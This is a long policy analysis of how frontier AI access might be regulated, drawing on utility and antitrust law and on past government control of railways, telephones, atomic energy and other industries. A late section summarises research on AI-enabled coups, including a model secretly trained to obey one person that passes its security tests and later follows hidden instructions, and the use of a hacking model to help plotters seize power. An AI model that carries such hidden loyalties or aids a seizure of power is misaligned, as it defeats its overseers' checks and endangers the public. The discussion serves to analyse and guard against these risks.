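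The bottleneck was central to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the main American precedent. Much of the Midwest's grain reached the market through warehouses in Chicago, where nine firms jointly set the price of storage. Illinois imposed a maximum charge, and the owners objected that this took their property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale's principle that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. An owner who puts property to such a use must accept public control for as long as the use continues. The Court noted that governments had long capped the charges of ferries, bakers, millers and innkeepers. Waite applied the principle even though grain warehousing was a new and fast-growing business, which helps anyone who wants to apply the case to AI.

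Justice Stephen Field dissented, writing that if a business became public just by being useful to the community, a legislature could fix the rent of every house. He would have limited the principle to owners who had dedicated their property to public use or received some special privilege from the government. An AI developer could make the same objection, since it has no government franchise. Later courts moved towards Field's view on prices. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court held that judges could check whether a regulated rate gave a company a fair return on its investment. Courts have since dropped that case's method of valuing the investment, but a rate that is far too low can still be unconstitutional.

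A modern utility usually has four duties:

1. It serves everyone who qualifies, for example by living in its area and paying the bills.
2. It doesn't discriminate unjustly, so it needs a relevant reason, such as a difference in cost, to treat customers differently.
3. It charges reasonable rates, which it normally publishes.
4. It doesn't withdraw a service without the regulator's permission.

The duty to keep supplying goes further than *Munn*, where Waite wrote that an owner could escape control by "discontinuing the use". Utilities often get an exclusive territory in return for these duties, but nobody has offered AI developers one.

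### How a regulator would set a price

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that regulators set rates to stop a monopolist from cutting output and raising prices, while still allowing a reasonable return on invested capital. The usual formula is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

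Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company uses it. Invested capital is what the company has spent on its assets but not yet recovered through depreciation.

Suppose a provider has just spent $6 billion on data centres and chips that will last six years, and $2 billion on training a model it expects to sell for two years. The regulator allows a return of 10%.

| Item | Calculation | First year |
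|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | Electricity, staff and security | $2.0 billion |
| Depreciation | $6 billion ÷ 6, plus $2 billion ÷ 2 | $2.0 billion |
| Taxes | Assumed | $0.2 billion |
| Return | 10% × $8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| **Allowed revenue** | | **$5.0 billion** |

If the provider expects to sell a quadrillion tokens that year, it can charge an average of $5 per million.

Under this formula, another $1 billion of chips would add $100 million to the first year's return, as long as the regulator accepted the purchase as necessary. The provider would therefore have a reason to build more data centres and train larger models than its customers need, which is probably the opposite of what many supporters of public oversight want.

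### The essential-facilities test

Without a new law, a company that a developer had refused could try antitrust law. The best-known test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI had built microwave towers to carry calls between cities, but it couldn't reach its customers' telephones without AT&T's local lines, and AT&T refused some of the connections. The federal appeals court held that a refusal like this breaks the law when four conditions are met:

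1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's local network met the test. MCI couldn't sensibly duplicate its millions of miles of cable, and AT&T gave no legitimate technical reason for refusing to connect MCI. But MCI lost its claim to connect with AT&T's long-distance lines, because building such lines was MCI's own business.

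A frontier model resembles the long-distance lines more than the local ones, because other developers are building their own models and Anthropic expected its lead to be short. The test also protects competitors, so it wouldn't help a hospital or software maintainer, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. Even a competitor might fail the test's feasibility requirement. The Seventh Circuit cited an earlier case in which limited space or an applicant's unsound finances could justify a refusal, so a shortage of chips or an applicant's poor security might too.

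The test has also lost much of its force since the Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals. A New York law firm that was a customer of one rival sued, claiming that Verizon had deliberately filled rivals' orders late. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had "never recognized" the essential-facilities doctrine, and he declined to adopt or reject it. He thought forced sharing could discourage investment and that judges were badly placed to set prices and terms. He also wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a short period, is what attracts talented people to a business, an argument that an AI developer with a six-month lead could make too.

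*Trinko* leaves some room for claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, highlights a 2020 appeals ruling that rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended all such claims. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court distinguished Verizon, which had never sold the disputed services to the public, from a power company that carried electricity for some customers and refused others. Anthropic is closer to the power company, because it already sells its restricted model to some users. Still, an excluded company would have to show that the refusal was anticompetitive, which is hard if the developer has a plausible security reason.

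Scalia added that the doctrine serves no purpose where an agency can already compel access. If Congress created such an agency for AI, excluded companies would probably have to rely on it for access rather than sue under antitrust law.

### Singh's case against Project Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, deputy director of an antitrust project at Yale, bases her argument in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (2026) on section 1 of the Sherman Act, not on the rules for a single monopolist. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Relying on it avoids much of the difficulty posed by *Trinko*, where the Court noted that joint action is more worrying than a refusal by one company. A joint refusal is also easier to remedy, because a judge can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms without setting a price.

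Singh sees two risks in Glasswing. More than 40 powerful companies were sharing technical data and best practices in private, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. Excluding everyone else could also amount to a concerted refusal to deal, which courts sometimes condemn without examining its effects. Google, for instance, could fix its browser before smaller competitors had the same chance, leaving them more exposed when the model became public.

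The argument is weak on whether there was an agreement to exclude. Anthropic says it picked the partners by its own criterion, and a supplier that picks its customers normally acts alone. A plaintiff would need evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had helped decide whom to exclude. The original limits on sharing findings are better evidence of an agreement. But Anthropic has since loosened them and begun to take applications, so the argument is weaker against the present arrangement than against the original one.

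If a plaintiff did prove an agreement, Anthropic would find it hard to defend the agreement on security grounds. Under the usual test, as the Seventh Circuit explained, a court considers how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Anthropic would have to argue that the restriction did little harm to competition, perhaps because it didn't last long.

Singh's modest remedy is for Anthropic to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. During the review, officials could examine whether the security reasons were genuine, how long the exclusivity would last and whether partners were using the model to improve their own products. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate. A letter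 wouldn't prevent a later government lawsuit or give an excluded company any right to the model, but the review would at least make Anthropic defend its restrictions to someone outside the programme.

### Rules set in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman expect antitrust cases to work less well than rules that apply before any harm occurs. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chips and cloud computing are highly concentrated, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominating the cloud. Although models change quickly, Narechania and Sitaraman think this basic structure is stable enough to regulate now, and that waiting would give the companies time to entrench themselves.

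One tool Narechania and Sitaraman propose is structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses that depend on its platform. A 1906 law stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own cargo. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from selling AI models. That would remove some conflicts of interest, but a separated company could still choose its users or charge some of them prohibitive prices. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore also propose open access at published, uniform prices, and would consider applying this to the models themselves.

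Regulators can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, but it is harder for them to see whether it treats all its customers alike. *The Inference Bottleneck* (February 2026) points out that a provider can charge everyone the same price and still put some customers in a slower queue, limit their requests or keep the newest version from them. It proposes regular audits with standard tests of service quality, but only where evidence shows that a provider is a gatekeeper. A formal model with the same title (April 2026) extends the analysis to developers that reserve their best model for selected customers. It also favours audits, and treats separating related businesses as a last resort because they are often cheaper to run together.

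These proposals mainly protect companies that build products on a supplier's model when that supplier also competes with them. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt report, likewise proposes requiring developers to serve third parties neutrally. Such rules would do little for a water company that only wants to use a model to check its own software, unless they also cover who gets access.

In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) proposes letting developers charge whatever they like but barring them from restricting any lawful use, including distillation. A developer could still exclude someone by quoting an absurd price. The comparison with a telephone company also fails for dangerous requests, because a telephone company carries a conversation between other people, whereas a model writes the attack code itself, and asking for that code can be lawful.

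### The duties applied to a frontier model

**Reasonable rates.** Rate-setting would probably achieve the least. Anthropic has already cut the price of its restricted model without any regulator, and customers of ordinary models can switch developers. Having several rivals in a market doesn't rule out regulation. *Munn* concerned nine firms, although they were fixing prices together. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will provide enough competition, because these models depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. They wrote before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources.

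Frontier models also become obsolete too quickly for the formula. A water main may last for decades, so a regulator can spread its cost over many years of bills. Suppose the imaginary provider's model becomes obsolete after six months, and it has to train two $2 billion models a year. Depreciation rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, and the price rises from $5 to $8 per million tokens even if no customers leave. If some leave, the rest must pay still more, or investors take the loss. A rate hearing could easily take longer than the model's six-month life. Rates depend on the costs and lifetimes of particular assets, so they can change quickly even if the structure of the industry is stable, as Narechania and Sitaraman argue it is.

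**Continued service.** Requiring developers to get permission before withdrawing a model would be dangerous in an emergency, when they may need to switch it off within hours. It would also be expensive otherwise, because developers would have to keep old models running on chips that newer ones need. Requiring advance notice when a model is retired for commercial reasons, and a prompt explanation after an emergency shutdown, would protect customers at a much lower cost.

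Utilities are supposed to serve everyone who qualifies and build enough capacity to meet demand, but an AI developer can't always get more chips in time. In the spring, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Officials worried partly about security and partly that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Running data centres as utilities, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose, wouldn't remove this problem. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) accepts that even a public AI utility would have to budget its computing power and decide whose requests come first.

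A more fundamental difference is that the model itself is dangerous. Connecting another house to the electricity grid doesn't make the neighbours less safe, but every new user of a hacking model adds some risk. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 18% with 200 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000. Vetting reduces the risk from each user, and a developer can cut off a stolen account, but the total risk still grows with the number of users.

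Of the duties imposed on utilities, the duty not to discriminate unjustly is the one that best suits AI developers. It doesn't require a regulator to calculate costs, and it allows a developer to refuse someone for a relevant reason. A developer could reject a bank with weak login security, but it couldn't accept one bank and reject an equally secure competitor because the first is an investor.

### Whether a duty to serve vetted users survives

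Several sources combine access with screening. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that licensing users at the model or cloud layer could reserve access for people with training, though they note this might make it harder for new companies to enter the market. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give access to the strongest systems based on legitimate need, safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Developers would host the models, identify users, log what they do and revoke access when necessary. The paper also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

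A duty to admit every vetted user would still work fairly well when developers compete and models age. The duty could end once the model, or one about as capable, went on general sale. Regulators wouldn't need to set rates, because a published price for all vetted users would be enough, with discounts for groups such as volunteer maintainers.

If chips are short, or if 5,000 qualified users would be too many to supervise, the developer can't serve them all at once and some have to wait. Its duty to serve every qualified user then becomes a duty to rank them fairly. The developer would publish its order of priority, based for example on how many people depend on an applicant's system and whether anyone else is already checking its code. It could draw lots between equal applicants. It would also have to justify any cap on numbers to an outside reviewer, because otherwise it could use the cap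 to exclude whomever it liked.

Somebody would have to keep the definition of a covered model up to date. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how American law had separate rules for telephones, broadcasting and cable until digital technology let one network carry all three, and it stresses the importance of an expert agency. A law that fixed today's hacking tests in its text could become obsolete much faster than those rules did, so Congress would do better to let an agency revise the tests.

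The most serious remaining objection is that developers could avoid the duty. If a restricted release triggered it, a developer could keep its model for internal use only, just as Waite's warehouse owners could stop storing grain, and defenders would get no access. Worse, the developer could release the model to the public too early. The duty would therefore have to be light enough to keep restricted release attractive, and a separate safety rule would have to cover early public release. Published criteria, one price list and a quick outside review would probably be light enough, but a full utility regime, in which developers faced rate hearings and needed permission to stop offering access, probably wouldn't be.

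## What happened when governments took control of strategic industries

A utility's owners still run the business, even when a regulator sets their prices. American governments have sometimes gone further by running an industry themselves, creating a company to run it, or keeping a veto over a private company. Six well-known cases show how such control works. They are less useful for measuring its average effect, because they aren't a random sample and two come from the First World War, when traffic, wages and prices were rising for other reasons.

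### The railways, 1917 to 1920

In November 1917 more than 180,000 loaded railway cars were waiting at East Coast ports, while shippers were short of 148,000 empty ones, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). The railways had set up a board to coordinate their traffic, but there was serious doubt about whether antitrust law allowed this, as Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, explains. They also couldn't raise money on reasonable terms. Their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, told Congress that voluntary cooperation would never be enough. It proposed either suspending most antitrust laws so that the companies could operate as one, or taking them over. President Wilson took them over in late December under a 1916 law on wartime transport. (President Truman had no such law behind him when he seized the steel mills in 1952.)

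The government rented the railways instead of buying them. It promised each company its average operating income from the three years before the takeover and agreed to keep the property in good repair. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, as director general, put experienced railway managers in charge of seven regions and told them to stop serving their own companies' interests.

Officials then decided who could send what. Customers needed permission to ship freight, which depended on an assurance that someone would unload it promptly. Railways could ignore the route a customer had chosen. Officials also cut passenger train mileage by more than 10% to make room for soldiers. Tying access to what the recipient could handle was sensible, and a similar rule might have helped the software maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports.

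Congestion eased within months, and Cunningham writes that the railways carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year. Financial History reports that they moved 6.4 million soldiers before the armistice and had a small surplus of freight cars by November. Much of the improvement came from sharing cars, tracks and terminals that competing companies had kept to themselves.

Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, puts the government's cost of controlling the railways at $1.85 billion or more, including a guarantee of the companies' income for six months after the railways were returned. Time later reported official estimates that add up to about $1.66 billion. Some of this cost reflected a decision about who should pay rather than waste. Dixon attributes the 1918 deficit of $200 million entirely to timing, because wage increases applied from January but higher rates took effect only around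 July, leaving taxpayers to cover the difference.

Dixon judges the first year a success on the whole but the second unsatisfactory, because officials could do little in 1919 except hold the system together while Congress decided its future. Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo, claimed that private control would have cost more, but he was defending his own record. Dixon thinks the comparison is pointless because the companies could not have cooperated well enough under the existing law.

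McAdoo wanted to keep federal control for five more years, but Congress returned the railways to private management on March 1, 1920. The *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921), an unsigned paper in the Federal Reserve's files, shows operating costs rising from about 85% of revenue in 1919 to 94% in 1920. This is limited evidence against private management, because two months of 1920 fell under federal control and the memorandum argued for a single federal railway company. Investment held up under both systems. By Cunningham's figures, capital spending averaged roughly $550 million a year under federal control and almost $750 million a year from 1920 to 1927.

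### The telephones and telegraph, 1918 to 1919

The government had a much weaker reason to take over the telephones. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how officials warned Congress about spies and a possible telegraph strike. Supporters presented the resolution as a precaution, and Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if there was a strike. He signed the resolution on July 16, 1918, and used the power six days later, although there was no strike.

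Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took charge of the network, had been studying public ownership since 1913. He sent the president a paper on why the government should own the wires (*AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson*). But the Post Office didn't know how to run a telephone system. Burleson left the companies' managers in place, and in December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

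AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did well under government control. Its contract maintained its dividend of $8 a share and made the government responsible for any losses. When AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, worried about raising money, the head of the telegraph company Western Union told him, "It's your salvation," explaining that the government could raise AT&T's rates. Burleson soon increased long-distance rates by 20% and approved higher local ones. Janson and Yoo put the total increase at roughly $50 million. State regulators won injunctions in ten states, but the Supreme Court overturned them. The system still lost money, and the Treasury had to pay about $13 million.

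Burleson controlled access partly through price. He allowed companies to charge $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, a fee AT&T had long wanted. He justified it by the need to save labour and materials during the war, and cut the fee to $3.50 a week after the armistice. He also said he would make long-distance companies connect, where practicable, with local companies that had no long-distance lines.

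Burleson was much less interested in preserving competition. He approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with Western Union's, he removed its officers and directors from control. Janson and Yoo conclude that his policy helped AT&T regain its monopoly, which a 1913 antitrust settlement had been holding back. Customers therefore had fewer choices long after the year of public control ended.

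By the summer of 1919, government control of the telephone networks had few supporters left. Customers resented the higher rates, state regulators resented losing their powers, and telephone workers had gone on strike against the government. The government returned the networks to the companies at the end of July.

### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

The atomic industry began under state control. The US government had built the first atomic bombs in secret, so Congress didn't have to take an industry from private owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also made information about weapons and the production of this material secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government.

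Private organisations still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but the Atomic Energy Commission decided who could have materials and information. It supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and researchers while keeping bomb designs from almost everyone. This early form of tiered access worked partly because the isotopes used to treat cancer couldn't be made into nuclear bombs. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate because the same model can serve both.

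The US government's nuclear monopoly served its military purpose. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954. But the monopoly didn't keep the technology from other countries for long, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. It also hadn't produced a commercial power station by 1954, when Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence.

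The US government stayed involved in nuclear power under private ownership. It kept ownership of the fuel until a 1964 law let companies own it too. It also owned the reactor at the first full-scale American nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which began operating in 1957. That year Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, because companies and insurers were unwilling to bear the whole risk. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in 1974.

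### Comsat and Intelsat

During the space race with the Soviet Union, Congress wanted an American communications satellite system quickly, but many members feared that AT&T would dominate satellites as it already dominated telephones. Some senators wanted public ownership, but the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company with public duties. Comsat raised $200 million in 1964 by selling half its shares to communications companies and half to the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

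The act required fair access for authorised users, which left the Federal Communications Commission to decide who qualified. In 1966 the commission ruled that Comsat should normally sell only to communications companies such as AT&T. A television network that wanted satellite time usually had to buy it from one of those companies, which might also own part of Comsat. A duty to serve approved AI users could have the same weakness if only the developers' business partners qualified.

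Comsat also managed Intelsat, an international body that eleven countries founded in 1964 to own and run the satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat began with about 61% of the votes. Other countries disliked this, and a new agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. Belfield's proposed AI partnership would also have to decide how to divide votes among its members.

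Intelsat's service was successful. Its first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at once. The yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 by the early 1980s, although better satellites explain much of the fall. Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company a year later.

### Conrail, 1976 to 1987

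Conrail is probably the closest precedent for Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over AI companies if investors abandon them. Penn Central, the largest railway in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970 and later threatened to stop running trains. Several neighbouring railways had failed too. Congress created Conrail to take over the lines worth saving, and it began operating in April 1976 with the federal government as its main owner.

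A federal planning body decided which railway lines Conrail would take over. Other lines went to state governments, the passenger railway Amtrak or solvent competitors, and some stayed with the bankrupt companies. A government that rescued an AI developer would similarly have to choose which models and data centres to keep running, and customers of the rest would have to find other providers.

Conrail repaired its tracks and trains with billions of dollars of public money, but its tax returns show combined losses of $2.2 billion from 1976 to 1982. Its finances improved after a 1980 law let railways set most of their own prices and abandon unprofitable routes more easily. Under a new chief executive, Stanley Crane, Conrail gave up 4,400 miles of line that carried only 1% of its traffic. In 1987 the government sold its 85% stake to investors for about $1.65 billion, much less than it had spent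 on the rescue.

The government owned Conrail both when it was losing money and when it became profitable, so ownership alone can't explain either result. Better management and looser regulation probably mattered more. The recovery also left some customers without service, which a public owner committed to wide access might have found hard to accept.

### The U.S. Steel golden share

Golden shares became popular in Britain in the 1980s, when the government sold state companies but wanted the power to block unwelcome buyers. It still holds one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce. In 2025 the United States required a golden share before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the sale in January on national-security grounds, but President Trump allowed it in June after the companies accepted government vetoes over certain decisions.

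The government has a single share in U.S. Steel that pays no dividend, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, reduce its promised investment of about $11 billion, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The government's stake in Intel, by contrast, is passive.

In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it changed its mind after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made clear that the administration would use its veto. The R Street Institute treats this as political interference with an unprofitable plant, though workers there might reasonably call it protection. It is too early to know how the arrangement will affect the company's investment or productivity.

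A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a sale of the company, a transfer of weights abroad or the release of a model. A veto over withdrawing a service could protect existing users, much as the steel veto protected the plant. But a golden share, like Senator Sanders's voting stake, would do little for a hospital that had never received access.

The main risk of a government veto is that officials will use it for whatever they want. In 2002 the European Union's highest court rejected a French veto over an oil company because it gave ministers too much discretion. The same day, the court accepted a Belgian veto over gas infrastructure that required ministers to meet strict deadlines and give reasons a court could review. Those conditions would suit AI too, and they are stricter than any that bound Lutnick in June 2026.

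### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Form of control | Who decided access | Results | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Wartime congestion | Government rented and ran private railways | Federal officials, through permits and priorities | Record traffic in 1918; total cost of about $1.7–1.9 billion | Return to owners under stricter regulation |
| Telephones and telegraph, 1918–19 | Fear of strikes and spies | Government possession under company managers | The Postmaster General, with industry executives | Rate increases of about $50 million; Treasury payments of $13 million | Return after a year, with fewer competitors |
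| Atomic energy, 1946–54 | The atomic bomb | State monopoly with private contractors | The Atomic Energy Commission | About 1,700 weapons by 1954, but no commercial power | Private reactors under licence; weapons stayed with the state |
| Comsat and Intelsat, 1962–2001 | The space race and fear of an AT&T monopoly | Private company with public duties, inside an international body | US regulators at home; Intelsat's members jointly | International service from 1965; charges down by more than four-fifths by the early 1980s | Privatisation |
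| Conrail, 1976–87 | Railway bankruptcies | Majority state ownership | Federal planners, then increasingly Conrail itself | $2.2 billion in losses by 1982, then profits | Sale of the government's shares |
| U.S. Steel, since 2025 | A foreign takeover | One share with specified vetoes | The company, for its customers | One planned plant shutdown reversed | Still in force |

### Whether state control harms performance

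The R Street Institute cites OECD reports that political interference makes state-owned companies less efficient and less accountable. The telephone case fits this claim fairly well, since government control brought higher prices, losses and strikes. However, wartime inflation was raising costs everywhere, and Burleson pointed out that telegraph rates rose 20% while other prices rose 100%. The railways' performance in 1918 is evidence against the claim, though the war helped them because managers, workers and passengers accepted restrictions they resented once the fighting stopped.

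Governments did best in these cases when officials had one urgent aim, such as moving soldiers or producing bombs, and could easily tell whether they were achieving it. They did worse when they had to balance prices, wages and investment for millions of customers. Deciding who gets a restricted AI model involves both kinds of work. Officials may be able to give power companies access quickly in an emergency, but that doesn't mean they would run a developer well for years.

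Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation of a communications network works best when the technology is fairly stable, people understand the risks and the network needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Atomic weapons didn't meet them either, yet the state developed them successfully, so a government programme can succeed without them. However, the weapons programme had only one customer and didn't have to make a profit.

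### Whether temporary control becomes permanent

McAdoo and Burleson both wanted to keep control after the war, but neither succeeded. The laws that authorised government control of the railways and telephones tied it to the war, and private owners kept their shares throughout, so the government could return the businesses to them. The government held its stake in Conrail for longer, but a 1981 law ordered officials to arrange its sale. Of the four completed or partly completed forms of direct state control, only the weapons monopoly became permanent.

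Some effects of temporary control did last. According to Dixon, the reaction against government operation of the railways turned into almost unanimous support for much more extensive regulation. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission new powers, including over minimum rates and railways' share issues. Burleson's mergers also outlasted his control of the telephones. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's June promises outlasted the export controls.

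A deadline in the law can limit government control, but Congress would also need to decide what happens to new rules, mergers and promises when it arrives. The government's share in U.S. Steel has no general expiry date, and future presidents may find it too useful to give up.

### Whether control requires ownership

A government clearly doesn't need to own a company outright to control its decisions. Wilson's government directed railways that it had only rented, and the US government can block some of U.S. Steel's decisions with a single share. Ownership mattered more financially. The government's majority stake in Conrail gave it a return when the company recovered, although taxpayers had also paid for the losses.

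Legal authority didn't always bring practical control. Burleson could dismiss telephone executives, but he needed people like them to run the network, and he ended up approving much of what AT&T had already wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission also relied on contractors, but it had its own technical staff and directed a programme that the government had started and paid for. A government that wanted practical control over an AI developer would probably need its own experts before it needed an ownership stake.

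### How closely AI developers fit these precedents

Frontier AI most clearly resembles atomic energy in its military value, because a model that can attack computer networks may help both an army and its enemies. It is also similarly concentrated, and the government could deal with a handful of frontier developers much more easily than with the 441 corporations that owned the railways in 1917.

AI also needs a lot of capital. Grogan estimates that training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. But investors are still willing to finance AI, whereas the railways of 1917 couldn't raise enough money and Penn Central was bankrupt. The government therefore has no comparable rescue to offer AI developers in exchange for control.

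A model's weights are very different from the products of earlier state-controlled industries because a thief can copy them. Nobody can copy a railway, and making plutonium requires a large industrial plant. Controls on data centres and advanced chips would resemble the controls on fissionable material more closely than controls on weights would.

The customers also differ. Officials in 1918 allocated space on trains that ran almost entirely within the United States, but AI developers sell worldwide. American officials who set priorities for AI access can therefore take a service away from people who have no vote on those priorities. Of the six cases, only Intelsat gave foreign members a formal share of decisions.

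Because the AI industry began in private companies, the telephone takeover is a more useful warning than the atomic monopoly. The government would take over systems that its own staff hadn't built, and would at first depend on the companies' engineers to run them safely. AI researchers could leave much more easily than telephone engineers could in 1918, when the government controlled the whole network and engineers had few other places to work.

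## Whether public control spreads power or concentrates it

When the US government took control of the telephones in 1918, Postmaster General Albert Burleson gained power over prices and mergers, but President Wilson didn't gain a new weapon. Control of a frontier model might give a president one, because a model that finds software flaws for a water company can also break into an opponent's computers. This is why people who think too few people control AI disagree about whether public control would help.

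Supporters of public control object that executives such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whom voters didn't elect and can't remove, are deciding who receives a strategically important capability. Opponents reply that a company can refuse to serve people, but it can't arrest them, tax them or take away their broadcasting licences. An official who controlled access to the strongest models could combine that control with all of those powers. After the June restrictions, John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, warned of a future in which "the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology", as Combs reported. Coleman was criticising the government, but his warning applies almost as well to the developers.

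Anyone who controls access can abuse it by reserving a model for a small group or by denying it to people they dislike. Research on seizures of power is mostly about exclusive access, while civil-liberties groups worry more about unfair refusals.

### How a small group might seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how AI could make it easier to seize power. Seizing power has always taken a lot of help. A general needs soldiers who will fire, a president who ignores an election result needs officials who will keep working, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

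Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

1. A head of government replaces human staff with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal.
2. Someone inside a developer secretly trains a model to be loyal to them. The model passes its security tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it later follows its hidden instructions.
3. A few people in a company or government keep for themselves a model that is far better than any human at strategy, weapons design or hacking, and use it before anyone else has an equivalent.

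Public control would change who is best placed to attempt each of these. If government inspectors examined the models, a company's executives would find it harder to plant secret loyalties in them. But a head of government would be closer to the systems that could replace disobedient staff. This reasoning is careful but untested, because it concerns a possible future in which AI outperforms people in most fields. No country yet has an army that can fight without human soldiers, for example.

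Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters might hack autonomous weapons during a crisis, disabling some and taking over others, so that loyal forces couldn't intervene. Even engineers with no security training got a working attack from Mythos Preview, so a group that once had to recruit several skilled hackers might now need only access to the model. Fewer people would then be in a position to refuse or report the plan. However, Mythos Preview's best-known simulated attack was on a network with no active defenders, and disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, because plotters who shut down a capital's communications would still need people to obey them.

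Restricting such a model reduces the number of possible plotters, but it gives a group planning a coup good reason to infiltrate, bribe or threaten the people who approve users, whether they work for Anthropic or the White House. Joint approval, which Anthropic and the government already use for the company's top tier, makes this harder because plotters would have to get past both. However, it also allows either one to exclude a legitimate user.

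### One national project or several developers

The danger from a small group controlling a model probably depends on how many organisations have a comparable one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several competing developers with a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

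A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, who may neglect safety to stay ahead. The benefit could be modest, because regulation might also slow a race, and competitors sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, did this with Fable 5. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Combining the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to slow down later, but China might respond by combining its own chips.

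It is also uncertain whether combining frontier AI development into a single project would reduce the risk of model theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target than any of the separate developers, so spies would try harder to steal from it, and perhaps start earlier.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose the project's misconduct. With no competitor to take its customers, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so people outside would probably get worse access. It would also work more closely with the government, because there is only one president to deal with. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, though it considers the question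 very uncertain and thinks nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

A government could try to avoid these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But officials could later withdraw these rules, whereas a company with real competitors has to keep selling to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an openly one-sided essay on the dangers of a single dominant project, also suggests that having several projects could remove much of the danger.

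The events of June weaken the case for relying on the number of developers alone to spread power. Within two weeks, the US government restricted the strongest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers are less independent of each other when they need the same official's goodwill, so soft nationalisation could concentrate power even if no companies merged.

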